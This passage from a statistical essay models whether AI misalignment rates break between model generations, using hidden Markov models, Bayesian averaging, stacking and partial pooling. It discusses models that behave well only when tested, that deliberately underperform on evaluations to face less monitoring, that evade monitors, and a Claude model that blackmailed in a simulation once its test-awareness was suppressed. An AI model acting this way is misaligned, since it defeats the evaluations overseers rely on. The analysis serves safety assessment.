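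Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, prove how much data a two-regime HMM needs if the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of each regime's distribution. Let p and q be the probabilities of leaving each regime. Three quantities matter: δ, a lower limit on both p and q; ε, a lower limit on |1 − p − q|, which measures how much the current regime reveals about the next; and ζ, a lower limit on the distance between the two regimes' distributions. For n observations, the parameters become learnable only when

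n × δ² × ε⁴ × ζ⁶

is large enough. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of observations needed to reach this threshold. Halving ε multiplies it by 16, and halving ζ multiplies it by 64. Rare switches, nearly random switches and similar regimes all make learning harder because the data begin to look like independent draws from a single mixture, and many different pairs of regimes can produce the same mixture.

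Assuming Poisson counts makes the problem much easier, because each regime then has only one unknown rate. But ordinary variation between generations may show up as extra switches or regimes, as in the Poisson change-point model.

Pohle and colleagues demonstrate the second possibility in simulations. They generated data from two regimes, added complications such as outliers, gradual changes over time and differences between individuals, and then fitted ordinary HMMs. AIC and BIC, the usual criteria for choosing the number of regimes, tended to select too many, because the extra regimes absorbed structure that the simpler HMM left out. The researchers doubt that any automatic rule can reliably choose a sensible number, and recommend also considering the purpose of the study, expert knowledge and checks of the fitted model. Six generations provide too little data even to attempt this choice.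 A two-regime Poisson HMM has four unknown parameters (two rates and two transition probabilities), and a three-regime one has nine, more than the number of counts.

The names of the regimes are also arbitrary. Papastamoulis (2015) explains in *label.switching* that if every regime has the same prior, swapping their labels changes neither the likelihood nor the posterior. Software that samples from the posterior can therefore call the bad regime "1" in some samples and "2" in others. If the true rates were 5 and 12, averaging over both labellings would give 8.5 for each regime, which matches neither. *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) uses a common solution, ordering the regimes by their means in every sample. This works when the regimes differ in mean, but not when they differ only in spread. Ordering also cannot show whether a high rate comes from misalignment,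 a faulty test or a more sensitive monitor.

### Regimes nobody has seen

An analyst may want to include a regime that no generation of AI models has yet entered, such as one in which models conceal their actions from monitors. Clean data can lower the probability of entering that regime but provide no information about behaviour within it. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) describes this limit of Bayesian analysis. When the data cannot determine every parameter, the posterior for some quantities is identical to the prior.

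This is easy to overlook, because software reports an average and an interval even when the data contributed nothing. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) gives the example of a probability with a Beta(2,2) prior and data that contain no information about it. The posterior is also Beta(2,2), with a mean of 50% and a 95% interval from about 9% to 91%. A reader who saw only this output could mistake it for a very uncertain measurement, but comparing the posterior with the prior would reveal the mistake.

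A regime that has not yet occurred can nevertheless dominate the forecast. Suppose an analyst has seen only the first five generations, is sure they were all in the low regime, and starts with the Beta(1,9) prior used earlier for the break probability. After four transitions without a switch, the mean switching probability falls from 10% to about 7%. If the unseen regime's rate has a prior mean of 50 per 1,000, the expected rate at generation 6 is about 8 per 1,000. If the prior mean is 500 per 1,000, the expected rate is about 40 per 1,000. The five counts provide no basis for choosing between these forecasts.

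### Assumptions that can supply the missing information

An informative prior uses outside knowledge, such as the rates researchers have measured in earlier failures. Suppose the analyst thinks high rates of 8, 12, 20 and 50 per 1,000 are equally plausible. The average likelihood ratio for a count of 12 is then about 13, and the probability of a switch at generation 6 is 59%, compared with 30% under the change-point model and 79% under the fixed rate. Using several rates is more defensible than using one, provided the list came from evidence other than generation 6, but it also assumes that the next failure will resemble past ones.

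The analyst can also let the switching probability depend on capability. Hamilton's survey describes HMMs whose transition probabilities vary with an observed quantity, which for AI models could be a capability index. For example, suppose the switching probability is 2% at generation 2 and its odds double with each generation as capability rises, so that it reaches 25% by generation 6. The posterior probability of a switch at generation 6 then rises from 79% to 92% with rates fixed at 5 and 12, and from 30% to 56% with the change-point model's Bayes factor.

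The data don't determine how steeply risk rises with capability. If the only switch occurs at the most capable generation, the best-fitting logistic curve is infinitely steep, jumping from zero to one somewhere between generations 5 and 6. Hamilton advises against elaborate descriptions of transitions even for recessions, because fitting them to only 11 recessions could easily lead to overfitting. The direction of the relationship is also uncertain, since Anthropic found only a loose link between capability and misalignment when it assessed its own models.

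Measured capability may also be wrong in the cases that matter most. According to Kumari, Anthropic's August risk report considers the possibility that a model would deliberately underperform on an evaluation to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Such a model would appear less capable than it is, so a capability-based HMM would give it a lower probability of having switched regimes.

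A third option is to assume that different developers' models share the same regimes. Five developers with six generations each provide 25 transitions. If no switches occurred, the 95% upper bound on the switching probability would be about 11%. But developers copy each other's training methods, and a new method could cause all of them to switch at once. If they always switched together, the 25 transitions would provide only as much information as five, and the upper bound would be 45%.

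The rates probably differ between developers. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests varied so widely that a rate that is normal for one developer could be alarmingly high for another. A more plausible model gives each developer its own low and high rates and shares only the transition probabilities, though this still assumes that developers are equally likely to produce a bad generation of models. Checkpoints within a single training run could provide many more observations, but regimes inferred from them may not correspond to differences between generations.

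### Regimes that produce the same test results

The hardest regime to detect is one in which an AI model behaves well only when tested. Suppose a model takes 5 misaligned actions per 1,000 tasks in tests under either of two regimes. In real use, it takes 5 per 1,000 if the regime is consistent and 50 per 1,000 if it is test-dependent. Any given test count is equally likely under both regimes, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. An analyst who starts with a 10% probability that a generation of models is test-dependent will still have 10% however many test tasks are run.

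In this case, Hamilton's filter would give the same regime probabilities for any sequence of counts. If the test-dependent regime is permanent and each generation has a 10% chance of entering it, its probability is 41% by generation 6 and 86% by generation 20. The increase comes entirely from the transition matrix, so an analyst who plotted these probabilities could mistake an assumption for growing evidence of deception.

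*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if two hypotheses about a model's alignment give every possible set of test results the same probability, no rule based only on those results can do better than chance at telling them apart. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that the two hypotheses predict the same behavior in tests and different behavior elsewhere. Whether real AI models fit this assumption is an empirical question. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to comply when given explicit signs of evaluation and behave differently without them. The experiment shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

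The test-dependent regime is perfectly indistinguishable from a consistent model only if the model recognises every test. If it recognised only 95% of them, the test-dependent regime would produce an average of 7.25 misaligned actions per 1,000 trials instead of 5, and about 7,000 trials would typically give a likelihood ratio of 20. If it recognised 99.9%, reaching the same ratio would take about 15 million trials. These figures assume the analyst knows that a consistent model's rate would be exactly 5 per 1,000. Without that knowledge, a measured rate of 7.25 could equally come from a consistent model that is slightly worse.

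More realistic tests can limit the problem. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between tests and real use, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between what the model observes and whether it is being tested. If a model has no clue about which situation it is in, I is zero and its behaviour cannot differ. To guarantee a difference of no more than 5 in 1,000 when the model has one simple yes-or-no clue, I must be at most 0.0000125. A model that used this clue to guess whether it was being tested, with both situations equally likely, would be right only about 50.25% of the time.

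Current tests appear to fall far short of this. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that each generation of OpenAI's models is better at recognising tests, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding tasks. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote that they were being evaluated. If tests and real tasks were equally common, using the presence or absence of such a statement to tell them apart would be about 67% to 90% accurate.

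All six models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more than whether they recognised that it was a test. Models that correctly inferred the purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they should resist malicious instructions. The researchers matched tests to real tasks only approximately, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the tasks. The forum post *models may behave worse when eval aware* also describes models taking misaligned actions after reasoning that a scenario was fictional. An analyst who adds a test-dependent regime should therefore allow its real-use rate to be higher or lower than its test rate.

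To tell the two regimes apart, we need evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Records of real use are the most direct source, provided a monitor can recognise misaligned actions in them. In the example above, the test-dependent model would take ten times as many misaligned actions in real use as the consistent model. A monitor that caught one in five of these actions would flag about 10 per 1,000 tasks for the test-dependent model and 1 for the consistent model. But this evidence arrives only after deployment, and a model that recognised the monitor could evade it too.

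Evidence from inside the model could be available earlier. In the Anthropic experiment mentioned above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to blackmail people in a simulated scenario after researchers suppressed internal signs that it recognised the test. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* explains that these were patterns associated with concepts such as "fake" and "fictional". The intervention changed the model's behaviour without changing the scenario, a type of difference that ordinary test counts cannot reveal. The experiment does not provide a rate of blackmail in real use, because suppressing these patterns may have other effects.

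Internal signs of test awareness are still fairly crude. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the internal activations of six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the probability that the probe correctly ranks a random pair containing one example of each, so 0.5 is chance.) The two sets of prompts also differed in topic and style, which may account for part of the probes' success. Each model stated no awareness of a test in at least 93.9% of its responses to an honesty benchmark, and the internal and stated signs barely agreed from prompt to prompt. Counting only explicit mentions of a test could therefore miss much of a model's awareness.

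A model may also recognise a test without behaving worse outside it, so an analyst would need an internal measure that distinguishes test-dependent models from consistent ones. Suppose such a measure raised an alarm for 70% of test-dependent models and 30% of consistent ones. An alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 and raise a 10% prior probability of test-dependence to 21%. To estimate the 70% figure, researchers would need models they already knew were test-dependent. They can build such models deliberately, but a measure that works on those may not work on models that became test-dependent during ordinary training.

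## Averaging over continuity and discontinuity

An analyst who cannot tell whether generation 6 marked a break can average over both possibilities. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) makes a forecast with each statistical model, then weights the forecasts by each model's probability given the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, present it as a remedy for the usual practice of selecting one model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data. That practice leads to overconfident conclusions because it ignores the chance that the selected model is wrong.

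Let Δ be the quantity to forecast, here the rate of misaligned actions at generation 7, and let y be the observed counts. For candidate models M₁, M₂ and so on, the formula is

p(Δ | y) = Σ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) × p(Mₖ | y)

where the sum runs over all the models. The first factor is the forecast from model k, and the second is that model's posterior probability:

p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / Σ p(y | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

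Here p(y | Mₖ) is the marginal likelihood, which the change-point calculations already supply. The analyst has to add only the prior probabilities, p(Mₖ).

In their review of Bayesian model averaging (BMA), Fragoso and Louzada (2015) report that averaged predictions have a lower expected loss than predictions from a single model when each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. David Draper pointed out, in a comment published with the paper by Hoeting and colleagues, that the practical gain can be modest. In that paper's study of liver disease, the high-risk group identified by BMA had a death rate of 81%, compared with 75% for the group identified by a standard selection method, but each figure had a standard error of 5 or 6 points. Draper expected averaging to matter least when observations greatly outnumber the predictors, but the choice of model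 matters much more with six generations.

### Forecasting generation 7

Suppose the analyst gives equal prior probability to two models of the running example, one with no break in the first six generations and one with a single break at an unknown position. The Bayes factor for a break was about 1.2, so the data hardly change the weights.

| Model | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Forecast for generation 7, per 1,000 |
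|---|---|---|---|
| No break so far | 50% | 45% | 6.0 |
| One past break | 50% | 55% | 9.4 |
| Average | | | 7.9 |

The forecast of 9.4 is an average over the possible positions of the change point. There is a 63% probability that the new rate began at generation 6, which gives a forecast of 10.8. Earlier starts give forecasts between 6.3 and 7.7, because the new rate is then estimated partly from the low counts.

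Changing the prior weights can only move the average forecast between 6.0 and 9.4. A 10% prior probability of a past break gives a forecast of 6.4, and a 90% prior gives 9.1.

Both models assume that generation 7 will have the same rate as generation 6. If there is also a 10% chance of a new break at generation 7, after which the rate would average 50 per 1,000, the forecast becomes 0.9 × 7.9 + 0.1 × 50, or about 12.1 per 1,000. Of that total, 5 comes from the possible new break, and the analyst cannot check this assumption against the six counts. Adding it raises the forecast by more than the difference between the two models' forecasts.

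A possible break can lower the forecast as well as raise it. If the new rate came from the exponential prior used so far, with a mean of 5, a 10% chance of a future break would lower the forecast to 7.6. Using a mean of 5 for a past break and 50 for a future one makes sense only if the analyst has reason to expect future breaks to be worse.

The average also hides the shape of the forecast. If the new rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50, the chance of 20 or more misaligned actions at generation 7 rises from about 1.4% to 8%, while the median count stays at about 7 or 8. A developer who read only "12.1 per 1,000" might plan for a moderately worse model, when the forecast is that the change will probably be small, with a low chance of a large one.

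### Estimating future breaks from past ones

Economists face the same problem when they forecast a series that has had structural breaks. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) estimates the size of future breaks from the sizes of past ones. It extends Chib's change-point version of the hidden Markov model by assuming that the parameters of every regime come from a common distribution, called the meta distribution. The more past regimes differed from one another, the wider this distribution is and the less useful older data are for predicting the next regime.

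The forecast combines several scenarios. If no break occurs before the forecast date, the analyst uses the parameters of the latest regime. If a break occurs, the analyst draws new parameters from the meta distribution. The analyst estimates the probability of a break by updating a prior with the length of the current regime, and uses Bayesian model averaging (BMA) to account for uncertainty about the number of past breaks.

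In the working-paper version, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) tested the method on monthly US Treasury bill rates. They fitted it to data from 1947 to 1997, in which they found six breaks, and forecast the next five years. The root mean squared error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to all the past data and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years. The improvement is large, but all the forecasts started from December 1997 and interest rates probably had only one break in the period that followed, so the 60 monthly forecasts are closer to a single success than to 60 independent ones.

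The economists had seven regimes, separated by six breaks, from which to estimate the meta distribution. The running example has at most two visible regimes. Suppose the analyst knew that their rates were 4.8 and 10.8 per 1,000 and assumed that the logarithms of regime rates follow a normal distribution. A 95% prediction interval for the next regime's rate would run from about 0.001 to 54,000 per 1,000, which covers nearly every possible rate and many impossible ones. With seven regimes of the same average and spread on the logarithmic scale, the interval would run from 1.6 to 32 per 1,000.

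Even with 50 years of monthly data, Pesaran and colleagues had to choose the prior for the spread between regimes carefully, because some values forced the regimes to look too much alike. For AI models, that prior would determine the results almost entirely. The method also assumes that the next break will resemble earlier ones, so an analyst could not use it to estimate the rate of a failure mode that no earlier generation had.

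### Wide priors favour continuity

In model comparison, a very wide prior increases the prior's influence on the result, even though an analyst with little idea of what rate a break would produce might choose one to reduce that influence. The table shows this effect in the running example for an analyst who chose generation 6 in advance, considers a break there as probable as no break, and changes only the mean of the exponential prior for the rates.

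| Prior mean, per 1,000 | Bayes factor for a break | Posterior weight on a break | Generation 6 rate if it broke | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 80% | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 72% | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| 500 | 0.3 | 24% | 13.0 | 7.8 |

The estimated rate after a break barely changes between the last two rows, but the Bayes factor falls by a factor of eight. As in the small Bayesian example, a vague prior on the size of a break weakens the evidence for one. A prior with a mean of 500 spreads its probability so widely that little of it lies near 12. The prior density at a rate of 12 is about 0.018 when the mean is 5, 0.016 when it is 50, and only 0.002 when it is 500. Raising the mean from 5 to 50 lowers the density only slightly because the narrower prior already made 12 rather unlikely.

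*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler case. If a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, normal priors with scales of 10, 100 and 1,000 are all almost flat over that range, so they give nearly the same estimate. But widening the scale from 10 to 100 divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10, and widening it from 10 to 1,000 divides it by roughly 100.

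Statisticians know this as Bartlett's paradox. By widening the prior, an analyst can make the evidence for a break as weak as desired, whatever the counts. In the closely related Lindley's paradox, Bayesian and classical methods give conflicting answers. For generation 6, the earlier p-value of about 1.5% suggests a break, while the Bayes factor in the last row favours no break by about 3 to 1. The Duke University lecture slides *Bayesian Model Averaging* (2018) warn that vague priors can lead to paradoxes even when they are proper (their total probability is 1).

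The last row is only illustrative, because the Poisson formula is a poor approximation at such high rates. A prior with a mean of 500 puts 14% of its probability on more than 1,000 misaligned actions in 1,000 trials. But the problem remains with exact binomial probabilities. A uniform prior over every rate from 0 to 1,000 per 1,000, which looks like the most neutral choice, gives a Bayes factor of about 0.17, or 6 to 1 against a break.

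Software defaults can therefore strongly favor continuity without the analyst noticing. It is safer to choose a prior that describes the rates a break could plausibly produce, fix it before seeing the newest count, and also report results under at least one narrower and one wider prior.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The 10% chance of a fresh break was invented. An analyst could instead base it on how often other technologies have jumped. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search by the research group AI Impacts for jumps in 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and five more produced between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the group's best guess at the trend by at least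 ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or sparse for the departure to be clearly remarkable.

These are counts of events, but a forecast for generation 7 requires a probability per generation. If each trend contained 20 steps at which a jump could have occurred (an invented figure), there would be 740 steps in all. The probability per step would be about 1.4% counting only the ten large jumps and 8.5% counting all 63 events. With a mean rate of 50 after a break, the forecast for generation 7 would be 8.4 using the lower probability and 11.4 using the higher one. The result depends on how many steps the analyst counts and which jumps qualify.

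Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity also depends on the expected trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing linearly or exponentially. Grace found that a hyperbola better fitted the sizes of British warships, the nearest available data. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only about 11 to 13 years early, and the eight or eleven discontinuities in the two warship trends disappeared.

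The choice of metric matters as much. The first transatlantic telegraph, also in 1858, was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Aircraft had been improving for years before 1919, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had enough range to make the trip without stopping. It then beat the fastest liners by a factor of about four. A model's ability to evade a monitor could likewise improve over several generations but affect the rate of undetected misaligned actions only once it exceeded the monitor's ability.

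AI Impacts' data probably overstate how common jumps are, because the group searched for them and offered bounties for examples. But its threshold for counting a jump is very high for AI. Claude Mythos Preview's jump above Anthropic's capability trend equaled about five months of progress at the old rate, far short of the ten years AI Impacts required. A break far too small to appear in this historical record could still double a developer's misalignment rate.

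### The case for approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on a form of the continuity hypothesis that it calls approximate continuity. It assumes that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. This assumption lets the company prepare for foreseeable capabilities and test its safeguards as models improve, without having to defend against arbitrarily capable systems now. The assumption allows for occasional surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

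Part of the argument is that when thousands of researchers work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones. If progress requires solving all of these, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they are alternative routes to the same goal, progress is a sum of many partly independent contributions, which varies less than any one of them. Shah and colleagues cite historical work by AI Impacts, which searched extensively for discontinuities and concluded that their base rate was fairly low.

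They also cite direct evidence from AI. One study predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute of the model it was predicting. Another predicted broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Individual tasks were less predictable. The researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to near-mastery in one step, and in the two they describe, training compute had grown about tenfold or more.

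Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement in the probability of getting each part right can look like a sudden jump. A smooth curve may also look broken when only five models span a wide range of sizes. Shah and colleagues concede that a smoother measure does not always solve the problem, because people often care about the completely correct answer and researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the jump.

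For misalignment rates, this case is weaker than it appears, because approximate continuity relates capabilities to inputs, while the analyst needs a forecast for the next generation. Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. A model trained with 100 times the computing power of its predecessor would gain 20 points in one release without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues allow for very fast progress over time if AI systems begin to do much of the research. They also note that users might discover a new technique that suddenly makes an already deployed model more capable, in which case the break would not coincide with a release.

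The argument from effort may not carry over to misalignment either. Developers work directly on raising capabilities, and a misalignment rate can change as a side effect of that work. Companies do try to lower these rates, but a single faulty grader can affect a whole generation of models, and there may be no bottleneck to limit the damage. Smooth capability curves are therefore good evidence against one cause of a break but weak evidence against others.

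### The sharp left turn

One argument for discontinuity that does concern misalignment is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in 2022. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will begin to generalise well across many new domains, while the alignment that developers achieved in training will fail to carry over. His proposed reason is that a system gets corrective feedback from the world on false beliefs and bad plans in every domain, but gets nothing comparable when its goals differ from those its developers intended.

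Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but once people were intelligent enough, they invented contraception. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a related argument about capabilities. Humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees despite a small genetic difference, which "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, beyond which a system becomes far more powerful.

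One reply is that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so a large potential went unused until selection began to favour the relevant skills, or until culture let people accumulate knowledge across generations. AI developers already optimise for general capability and train their models on much of what people have written, so less unused potential may remain. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most persuasive argument for discontinuity, and note that a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They still expect a small effect, because other technologies also have thresholds and rarely improve in sudden jumps.

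These replies are stronger against the claim that capabilities will jump than against the claim that alignment will fail to generalise. Capabilities could improve smoothly while a model's goals diverged from its developers' intentions in situations that only the newer model could reach. A better answer to the second claim is that earlier models would probably show smaller failures of the same kind, which developers could study and correct. Soares's position requires those failures to be absent or the corrections to stop working at the turn.

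This makes the argument hard to convert into a weight. If a sharp left turn at generation 7 would leave the first six generations looking normal, the six counts cannot change its probability, just as test counts could not reveal a test-dependent model. The argument also does not specify a rate, although it implies one far above any measured so far. An analyst persuaded by it should raise both the probability of a break and the assumed rate after it.

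Together, the historical record and DeepMind's evidence make a large capability jump at any particular release look unlikely, which is a reason to doubt very high weights on discontinuity. But neither measures how often misalignment rates break between generations, so an analyst could defend a break probability of 1% or 30% without contradicting either.

### When every candidate model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) treats each model's weight as the probability that the model is true, which makes sense only if one of the candidate models is true. Statisticians call that case the M-closed setting. In the M-complete setting, the analyst has a true model in mind but cannot use it directly, perhaps because the calculations are intractable. In the M-open setting, the analyst cannot write down the true model. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points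 out that conventional BMA assumes the M-closed setting, and that the usual software does so by default.

Misalignment data almost certainly belong in the M-open setting, because nobody believes that a model's rate is exactly constant for several generations and then moves once to another constant. With enough data, BMA nevertheless puts all its weight on the model closest to the truth, however wrong that model is. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and eight candidate distributions with means of 1 to 8. As the sample grows, the weight on the candidate with a mean of 3 approaches 100%, although a mixture that also included the one with a mean of 4 would predict better.

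In the running example, extra trials can produce the same false certainty. If the developer had run 10,000 trials on each generation and every count had been ten times as large, the Bayes factor for a break at generation 6 would have risen from 3.9 to about 460 billion. The extra trials would show that generation 6 had a higher rate, but not that a lasting break had occurred. The higher rate could also be ordinary variation between generations, which neither model allows for, and BMA can divide the weight only among the models the analyst includes.

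The results also depend on how the analyst lists the models. Suppose the analyst enters the five possible break positions as five separate models alongside the model with no break, and gives all six equal weight. The prior probability of a break is then 83%, not 50%. The posterior probability rises from 55% to 86%, and the forecast for generation 7 rises from 7.9 to 8.9. An analyst who describes several kinds of discontinuity and one kind of continuity could do this by accident. Dividing the weight first between continuity and discontinuity, and then among the versions of each, avoids the problem.

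Weighting statistical models by likelihood is riskier when a language model proposes them. There is no reason to expect the true model to be among the proposals, so the weight can concentrate on a single wrong one. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) considers this case and recommends stacking instead.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the best predictions. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability it gives to the observation left out. After doing this for every observation, the analyst finds the weights wₖ, none negative and all adding up to 1, that maximise

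(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ]

where y₋ᵢ means all the data except observation i. The weights no longer represent the probability that a model is true. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for choosing predictions by cross-validation in this way when the analyst cannot use the true model. Unlike BMA, stacking is also unaffected in principle by duplicate models.

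In simulations by Yao and colleagues, stacking usually predicted better than BMA when none of the candidate models was true. But they warn that the weights can be unstable in very small samples, and they found that the underlying estimates were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. The model with one break at a known position has two rates, so by that standard it needs at least ten generations.

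The running example shows how severe the problem is with six. The table compares the single-rate model with one that has a break at generation 6, for different possible counts at that generation. BMA gives the two models equal prior odds.

| Count at generation 6 | BMA weight on a break | Stacking weight on a break |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 0% |
| 9 | 48% | 55% |
| 10 | 58% | 100% |
| 12 | 80% | 100% |

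Two more misaligned actions in 1,000 trials would move the stacking weight from one extreme to the other. Yao and colleagues also propose, as a compromise, repeatedly reweighting the observations at random and averaging the resulting model weights, which keeps the averages away from 0% and 100%. That would make the result more stable, but it would not add any generations to the data.

A more basic limitation is that stacking, like any method that scores models on past generations, cannot set the weight for an event that occurred in none of them. Suppose the analyst adds a model in which every generation's rate is drawn from the severe distribution with a mean of 50. This model gives each of the six observed counts a lower probability than the model with a break at generation 6 does, so stacking gives it a weight of exactly zero. That weight correctly reflects the model's poor predictions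 for the first six generations, but a severe break at generation 7 would not have affected those generations.

### Reporting a range of weights

The data cannot determine how probable a future break is, so the analyst can report how the forecast depends on that probability. The table starts from the averaged forecast of 7.9 and varies the probability of a new break at generation 7 and the mean rate that would follow the break.

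| Probability of a fresh break | Mean rate 20 | Mean rate 50 | Mean rate 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 12.1 | 27.1 |
| 30% | 11.5 | 20.5 | 65.5 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of eight, while the two models of the past give much closer figures, 6.0 and 9.4. An analyst with limited time should therefore shift some of it from refining the test for a break at generation 6 to working out what a break at generation 7 could look like. Models that gradually discount older generations would change the starting figure of 7.9, but the forecast would still depend on what is assumed about a break at generation 7.

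A range this wide can still help someone decide whether to release a model if the analyst works backwards from the decision. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if the expected rate exceeds 15 per 1,000. If a break would bring a mean rate of 50 per 1,000, the developer should add them whenever the probability of a break is above about 17%. The threshold falls to about 4% if the mean rate would be 200, and rises to 59% if it would be 20. Two people who put the probability at 20% and 40% would therefore agree to add safeguards in the first two cases. They would also agree not to add them in the third, unless one of them raised their estimate above 59%.

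An analyst may still need a single averaged figure, for example as an input to a fault tree for the whole risk. If so, the analyst should publish the weights and each model's forecast alongside it. A reader who puts the chance of a new break at 2% rather than 10% can then recalculate the average, which falls from 12.1 to 8.7.

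## Carrying evidence from older models to a new one

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports rely partly on the record of earlier models. In February, Anthropic reasoned that it had deployed its previous models so widely, including in fairly high-stakes work, that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals. It had seen none, so it inferred that its training methods tend to produce models without such goals, and that Claude Opus 4.6, which resembled Opus 4.5 in training and capability, was very unlikely to have them.

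Anthropic said this argument requires that the earlier model be similar in training and not dramatically less capable, and that the company had a good view of how that model behaved in use. Anthropic called this "not a fully general form of argument", because it cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. In April, Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. According to the forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the argument was used again in August as part of the case that Mythos 5 and Model 2 are very unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment.

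### The assumption behind the argument

The argument treats the new model as one more draw from the population that produced the earlier ones. Statisticians call such draws exchangeable, meaning that before seeing results, the analyst has no reason to expect one to differ from another in a particular direction. The argument also requires a good chance that a misaligned model would have been detected.

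Even if both assumptions hold, a few clean models support only moderate confidence. Suppose an unknown share of models are severely misaligned, and an analyst initially considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next model is misaligned after k clean ones is 1/(k + 2). Five clean models bring it down to 14%, and reaching 1% would take 98. If each misaligned model had only a 50% chance of being detected, five apparently clean models would leave the chance at 27%. An analyst who expects misalignment to be rare will get lower figures, but most of the reassurance then comes from the prior. Besides this record, Anthropic cites its alignment assessments and evidence about what its models are capable of hiding.

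The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Anthropic trusts the clean record because it believes earlier models lacked the covert capabilities to hide misaligned goals across so much use. But a stronger successor is especially likely to differ from those models in its covert capabilities.

### Partial pooling

An analyst who thinks the generations are related but not identical can use partial pooling, which estimates each generation's rate from its own data and, to a lesser degree, from the others'. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that other researchers have recommended for nuclear safety systems. This version treats each system's failure rate as an independent draw from a common distribution whose shape is uncertain. Data from older systems narrow down the shape, which gives a prior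 for the new system.

For generation 6 of the running example, the partially pooled estimate is

6.0 + w × (12 − 6.0), where w = τ²/(τ² + 6.0)

Here 6.0 is both the average count over the six generations and the approximate sampling variance of a single count, and τ is the spread in true rates between generations. If τ is zero, w is zero and the estimate for generation 6 is the common average, but if τ is very large, the estimate is close to that generation's own count of 12. The last column of the table shows how well each value of τ fits the six counts, assuming the true rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 6.0.

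| Spread between generations (τ), per 1,000 | Weight on generation 6's own count | Estimate for generation 6 | Likelihood of the six counts, relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 40% | 8.4 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 60% | 9.6 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 81% | 10.8 | 0.10 |

Spreads of 0, 1 and 2 fit the counts almost equally well, so the analyst's prior for τ largely determines whether the estimate is close to 6 or above 8. Only a spread of about 5 fits clearly worse. The forecast for generation 7 is about 6.0 for every τ in the table, but its standard error ranges from 1.0 when τ is 0 to 5.5 when τ is 5.

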